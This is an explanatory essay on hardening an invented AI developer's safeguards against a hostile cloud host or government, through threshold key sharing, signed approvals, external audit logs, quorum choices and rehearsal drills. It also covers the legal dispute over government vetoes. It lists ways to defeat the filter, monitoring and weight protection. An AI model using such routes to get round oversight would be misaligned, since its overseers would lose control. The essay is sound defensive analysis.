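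Tarn picks three authorities: itself, a French security company and a Japanese university (both also invented). Each runs its own servers and staff accounts on equipment the host does not supply, and the host has no vote.

Cooperation of this kind is slow and expensive, so Dauterman and colleagues propose a design that one developer can set up alone and outsiders can audit. They report that when the non-profit Internet Security Research Group set up a service to act as the second party in other organisations' systems, the organisations involved had to debug and test together without a common release process. Meta needed months to bring a new advertiser into a system that the two companies ran jointly. Such delays would matter to a developer that releases a new model every few weeks, so Tarn should ask the outside authorities to approve only a few kinds of action.

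### Approvals the host cannot forge

Tarn's old release tool accepted two login tokens from the host's identity service, which could have forged both. In the new design, each approver signs the fingerprint of the exact version awaiting release, using a private key held on a small hardware device. The three authorities keep a list of the approvers' public keys and check the signatures themselves, without using the identity service, so a forged login can't approve a release.

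Tarn uses the same procedure for changing the filter's rules, turning off the monitoring program and giving someone access to the weights. Employees can keep using the host's identity service for email and test machines.

An attacker's easiest target is now the list of approvers. An administrator who can add names alone could add a fake employee. Two of the three authorities must therefore agree to any change in the list, including replacing a lost device, since falsely reporting a lost key is an obvious way to trick them. Approvers can also sign the wrong thing if somebody has tampered with their laptops, so they should compare the fingerprint with one from a separate computer that built the same source code.

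### How threshold key sharing works

The authorities also control the master key that protects the weights. If each had a full copy, any one could use it alone. Threshold key sharing instead gives each authority a share, and it takes a chosen number of shares, the quorum, to do what the whole key does.

The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on simple geometry. Suppose the secret is the number 42 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Choose a random slope, say 7, and draw the line

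*y* = 42 + 7*x*

Each person gets one point on the line. At *x* = 1, 2 and 3 the values are 49, 56 and 63. Any two points determine the line, which crosses *x* = 0 at 42. One point isn't enough to find that crossing, because a line through it could cross at any number. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around, so that a single share reveals nothing. A quorum of three uses a curve that takes three points to determine, instead of a line.

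Threshold decryption lets the authorities use their key shares without sending them to one computer to rebuild the key. If they did, whoever controlled that computer would get the key. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) describes threshold decryption as a way to use several decryption devices when nobody trusts any single one. Each party applies its share to the encrypted data and returns a partial result, and combining the partial results gives the decrypted data.

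Tarn's model would start like this.

1. The host starts Tarn's program, which contains the filter and the monitoring software as well as the code that runs the model. The hardware signs a report of what is running.
2. The program sends the report to the three authorities. Each one checks the hardware's signature, the program's fingerprint and the signatures of Tarn's two approvers.
3. Each authority that is satisfied partly decrypts the data key for the weights. It encrypts its partial result so that only this program can read it.
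4. The program combines two partial results, recovers the data key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

If the host starts a version without the filter, the fingerprint is wrong and no authority helps.

If Tarn created the master key and then divided it into shares, it could keep a copy of the whole key. Dauterman and colleagues surveyed companies that guard cryptocurrency keys and found the same weakness. Those companies protect customers only if the company is honest when it sets the system up, which customers cannot check. Cryptographers have protocols that let the parties generate their shares jointly, so that the whole key never exists in one place. Any emergency backup must also stay divided, because anyone who opened a safe at Tarn containing the complete key could bypass the quorum.

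### A working example at Signal

The messaging service Signal has built a system of this kind. Its users can back up a secret key under a short PIN, and Signal does not want to be able to read the key. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system splits each user's secret among three clouds, each with a different kind of protected hardware: Intel's in Microsoft Azure, AMD's in Google Cloud and Amazon's Nitro in AWS. An attacker who takes over two of the clouds and their hardware still cannot recover the secret.

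The system costs $0.0025 per user per year and recovers a key in about a third of a second. By July 2024, Signal had released part of it to millions of users and was still introducing the rest.

Signal's system is good evidence that sharing a key among rival hyperscalers is practical, but Tarn's problem is harder. Signal protects a tiny secret that a user rarely needs and reads on their own phone, while Tarn has to decrypt an enormous file on its host's machine and keep using it there. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025), which proposes that hyperscalers jointly compute on customers' divided data, calls them "economically motivated to not collude". That is a sensible assumption about commercial rivals, but it does not cover an order from a government they share, and all three of Signal's clouds belong to American companies.

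### How many parties should have to agree?

Some invented probabilities show what the choice of quorum does. Suppose each authority has a 0.01 chance of subversion in a given year, independently of the others. With *p* for that chance, the probability that an attacker gets at least two of the three is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.0003

If there is also a 0.005 chance that one government compels all three, the total probability is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0003, or about 0.0053, and nearly all of it comes from the government.

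Requiring all three authorities lowers the risk to 0.01³, or 0.000001, if their risks are independent. But if each authority is unavailable 1% of the time, at least one is unavailable about 3% of the time (1 − 0.99³), so Tarn cannot start a machine for roughly eleven days a year.

| Rule | Subverted independently | With a 0.005 chance of a common order | Blocked by absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One authority | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1% |
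| Any two of three | 0.0003 | 0.0053 | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.000001 | 0.005 | 3% |
| Any three of five | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 0.001% |

Requiring three of five authorities does better than two of three on both counts, but it means finding two more trustworthy organisations. No rule in the table gets the total below 0.005, because the common order defeats all of them.

Tarn can reduce that risk only by choosing authorities that answer to different governments. Suppose each of the three authorities answers to a different government, which has an independent 0.005 chance of compelling it. Each authority's chance of subversion rises to about 0.015, but the chance of losing two of them is only about 0.0007, an eighth of the earlier 0.0053. The improvement would be smaller if the governments were allies that compelled authorities at each other's request. As a rule of thumb, no government should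 be able to give orders to enough authorities to form a quorum. Two American companies and a French one, with a quorum of two, fail this test.

These figures cover only the release of the key. A 0.01 chance that the host can read the running machine's memory would be far larger than the independent risk under any rule that needs more than one authority, and a better quorum would not reduce it.

When every key holder must take part, one lost key can block the whole process. This happened in 2025 to the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members include many of the world's experts on this subject. It held an online election in which three trustees each held part of the decryption key. The association required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude to learn individual votes or decide the outcome, according to its announcement, reproduced in the mailing-list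 post *When your security is too secure*. One trustee irretrievably lost his key, and the association had to void the election, as Schneier recounts in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. It then adopted a two-of-three rule and written procedures for trustees, according to DIGIT.

The association could hold another vote, but training another model would be expensive for Tarn, so requiring two of the three authorities is probably the better rule for the weights. Tarn might still require all three for rare, reversible decisions such as approving a weaker filter, because a missing authority would only delay the change.

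### Logs in other hands

In the old design, the host could alter or delete Tarn's audit log. In the new one, Tarn's program numbers and signs each entry, adds a fingerprint of the entry before it, and sends the result to all three authorities within seconds. If anyone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one, and a gap in the numbers shows that an entry is missing. For the most sensitive actions, such as changing a permission, the program waits for receipts from two authorities before it acts.

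If Tarn does not want a French company and a Japanese university to read its users' questions, it can send them only fingerprints of those entries and keep the text itself. The fingerprints would show whether somebody had altered the text but could not restore it, so Tarn also needs at least one full encrypted copy stored away from the host.

Copies made outside the host still cannot record what the host never reports, such as a change to its control plane.

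### Outside checks on the running software

The authorities need reason to believe that the fingerprint they approve belongs to a safe program. Dauterman and colleagues propose that the developer publish its code and that protected hardware in each part of the system keep a permanent list of the versions it has run. Anyone could then build the code, compare fingerprints and check that all the lists agree.

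If Tarn did not want to publish its code, it could show it to a few outside reviewers. The authorities would release a key to a new version only after the reviewers had read the changes and built the new version themselves. Connell and colleagues describe a comparable rule at Signal, where one version of the server software cannot pass users' secrets to the next, so each user's app decides whether to store the secret with the new version.

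Dauterman and colleagues admit that their design gives only limited protection when the developer is the attacker, because a backdoor in an update can be very hard for reviewers to spot. They suggest that operators of highly sensitive systems consider giving up the ability to update them. That would suit a small program that guards a key, but it would be a poor fit for an output filter, which needs new rules whenever users find a way around it.

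Reviewers can also test the filter from outside by opening ordinary accounts and regularly asking questions that it should block. If answers started coming through, they would know something had changed, even if every signature was valid. The host could not easily leave the filter on for only these accounts if it could not tell them from those of real customers.

### Rehearsing a hostile host

Companies often practise for a fire or a ransomware attack. Tarn should also practise for a morning on which its host starts following somebody else's orders. It gives a test team the powers that the host would have, as far as it can imitate them, and asks the team to

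- start an altered program and request the key;
- log in as an approver and release a new model;
- cut the connection to the authorities while the model keeps running;
- restore an old copy of a machine that has a known flaw;
- shut everything down, so that Tarn has to restart with another provider.

Tarn records how long it takes to notice each attempt and who has to be awake to respond. The team might find embarrassing weaknesses, such as the approvers' emergency phone numbers being in a document that can't be opened without the host's identity service.

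The outside authorities should take part, because they will face problems of their own. Someone at the Japanese university might lose a device, or the French company might receive a court order it cannot discuss. Tarn's contracts should require each authority to contest a doubtful order and, where the law allows, tell the others about it.

### Stop or continue?

The new checks will sometimes fail, usually because of a broken network cable or an expired certificate. Tarn has to decide beforehand what its system will do when that happens.

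If the model keeps answering when a check fails, an attacker can disable a safeguard by making its check fail. Stopping the model instead prevents this silent misuse, and users notice the stoppage at once. But then anyone who can make an essential check fail can halt the service. If Tarn needed approval from all three authorities, any one of them could halt it by refusing, and could demand money or concessions to relent. If it needed only two approvals, it would take two refusals to halt it. A government that could not remove Tarn's filter might still shut Tarn down by pressing two authorities to withhold approval.

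An hour's outage is an annoyance for a chatbot's users, but if hospitals or an electricity network rely on the model, an outage could be more dangerous than an hour without an audit log. Tarn can choose how to respond to the failure of each safeguard. If the filter fails, the model stops. If monitoring fails, Tarn has, say, fifteen minutes to repair it before the model stops. If a release approval is missing, the previous version can keep running.

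A machine that already has the weights is the hardest case, since it no longer needs the authorities. Tarn could write the program so that it needs fresh permission from two authorities after every 100,000 answers and erases the weights if it gets none. The host could then no longer keep using the machine indefinitely by cutting it off from the authorities. However, someone with physical access may be able to reset the count by restoring an older copy of the memory. Connell and colleagues address the same attack on Signal's limit on PIN guesses. They keep the count on several machines, and their defence tolerates an attacker who resets two machines in a cluster, but a host that owns every machine could try to reset more.

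### The redesigned safeguards

The table shows Tarn's six safeguards after all these changes. "Authorities" means Tarn, the French company and the Japanese university.

| Safeguard | New arrangement | Who can still defeat it | If a check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight encryption | Two authorities release the key to an approved program | Two authorities; anyone who can read the protected memory | New machines do not start |
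| Role-based permissions | Access to the weights needs signed approval and two authorities | Two authorities | Nobody new gets access |
| Two-person release approval | Approvers sign the exact version with their own devices | Two authorities; dishonest approvers, if the reviewers miss the change | The old version keeps running |
| Output filter | Part of the approved program | All three authorities, by approving a weaker one; anyone who copies the weights from memory | The model stops |
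| Misuse monitoring | Part of the approved program, with alerts going to the authorities | Two authorities; anyone who copies the weights; the host, for a few minutes, by blocking alerts | The model stops after fifteen minutes |
| Audit log | Signed, numbered entries held by all three authorities | All three, for entries they have received; the host, for its own actions | Sensitive actions stop, and answers continue |

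Under the original design, the host could defeat all six safeguards by impersonating Tarn's staff. Preventing this is the redesign's biggest gain, and it came mostly from moving identity and approvals away from the host, which needs no exotic cryptography. A developer that can make only one of these changes should probably choose that one.

The host can still attack a running machine physically. The weights are readable inside the protected memory, and researchers broke into such memory with cheap equipment in 2025. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by a specialist who had warned of the problem a year earlier, calls the hardware's physical security "brittle". Soldiers who seized the data centre could attack the machine in the same way. The authorities could refuse to release any more keys, but they could not take back a copy of the weights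 already made.

A quorum also doesn't protect Tarn from an order addressed to Tarn itself. A government can tell Tarn to close the service, as the United States in effect told Anthropic to do with two models in June 2026. It can also order Tarn to ask the authorities in the quorum for a weaker filter and to keep the reason secret, and they might mistake the request for routine maintenance. Or it could have Tarn's staff train a different model outside the quorum's control. Tarn's own leaders could do the same without an order.

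### Who should be able to overrule a safeguard?

So far the redesign treats a government as another attacker, and many people think that is wrong. An elected government has a mandate to defend the country and enforce its laws, and neither Tarn nor a Japanese university has that mandate.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes this case about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. His institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but argues that it cannot become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The institute adds in its brief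 that a supplier able to withhold, alter or place conditions on critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had similarly told Anthropic in February that other suppliers would never have "any veto power" over his department.

This argument is strong, because voters can remove a president but not a company's board. The Pentagon also could not replace Claude immediately. Anthropic pointed out in a motion, summarised by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, that the Pentagon required it to keep supplying the model for up to six months after the designation. Thayer would object even more to Tarn's quorum, because it would let two foreign institutions refuse a change that the American government had lawfully ordered.

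The opposing argument is that a safeguard against helping anyone seize power illegally has to bind the people most able to try, including heads of government. If a head of government can have it removed by sending Tarn a letter, it restrains only people who were never much of a threat. The letter would probably look lawful when it arrived, with the right signature and a reference to an emergency, and a court might find it unlawful only a year later, too late to matter.

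In October 2026, seventeen former national-security officials asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their brief as saying that no company can keep a promise of safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". The signatories served in administrations of both parties and include Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence. They were defending a company's freedom to set limits on its product, which is a more modest goal than creating a safeguard the government cannot remove.

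The appeals judges also disagreed about restrictions that a contractor imposes openly. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered authorised and necessary, according to ETV Bharat. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon might still treat Tarn as a risk even if Tarn were completely open about its quorum.

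Each side accepts part of the other's case. Thayer agrees that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A developer that declines to sell a product has much less power than one that can stop an operation halfway through. The two sides still disagree about who should decide whether an order is lawful, and whether that decision should come before or after the safeguard is removed.

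### Lawful orders that someone can see and contest

Tarn could build its safeguards so that a lawful order takes effect, but not secretly or on one official's authority alone. It could do this in several ways, which work best together.

One option is to make changes visible by requiring an entry in a public log for every new version of the filter. If the details were classified, the public could see only that a change had happened and when, while a court or a legislative committee could read the full entry.

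Tarn could also delay changes to the most important rules, perhaps by three days, to give itself or one of the authorities time to go to court. A judge could shorten the wait in an emergency. Changes made this way could expire after, say, 90 days unless somebody renewed them.

Finally, public institutions could hold some of the shares. If removing the rule against helping a coup required shares from a court and an independent regulator as well as from Tarn, neither the president nor Tarn's chief executive could remove it alone. This answers much of Thayer's objection, because the people able to refuse would be public officials acting under law. Britain already requires both a minister and a judge to approve its secret notices about encryption.

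Three days is a long time in a war, so a military customer might reasonably buy a model with no waiting period. Tarn could apply the delay only to a short list of rules whose removal would help someone take power, and let ordinary military restrictions change faster. People would argue over the list, but they could do so in advance and in public.

Courts and regulators can also fall under the control of the person they are supposed to restrain, and in a successful coup they usually do. Foreign authorities are harder to capture, but they have the weakest claim to overrule an elected government. Tarn could compromise by giving foreign authorities the power to delay and publicise a change, while leaving the final decision to domestic institutions.

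Tarn cannot guarantee visibility by itself. If an American court could use a gag order to keep a change in a safeguard secret, Tarn's public log would be illegal just when it was most useful, unless Congress required at least the sealed entry to appear.
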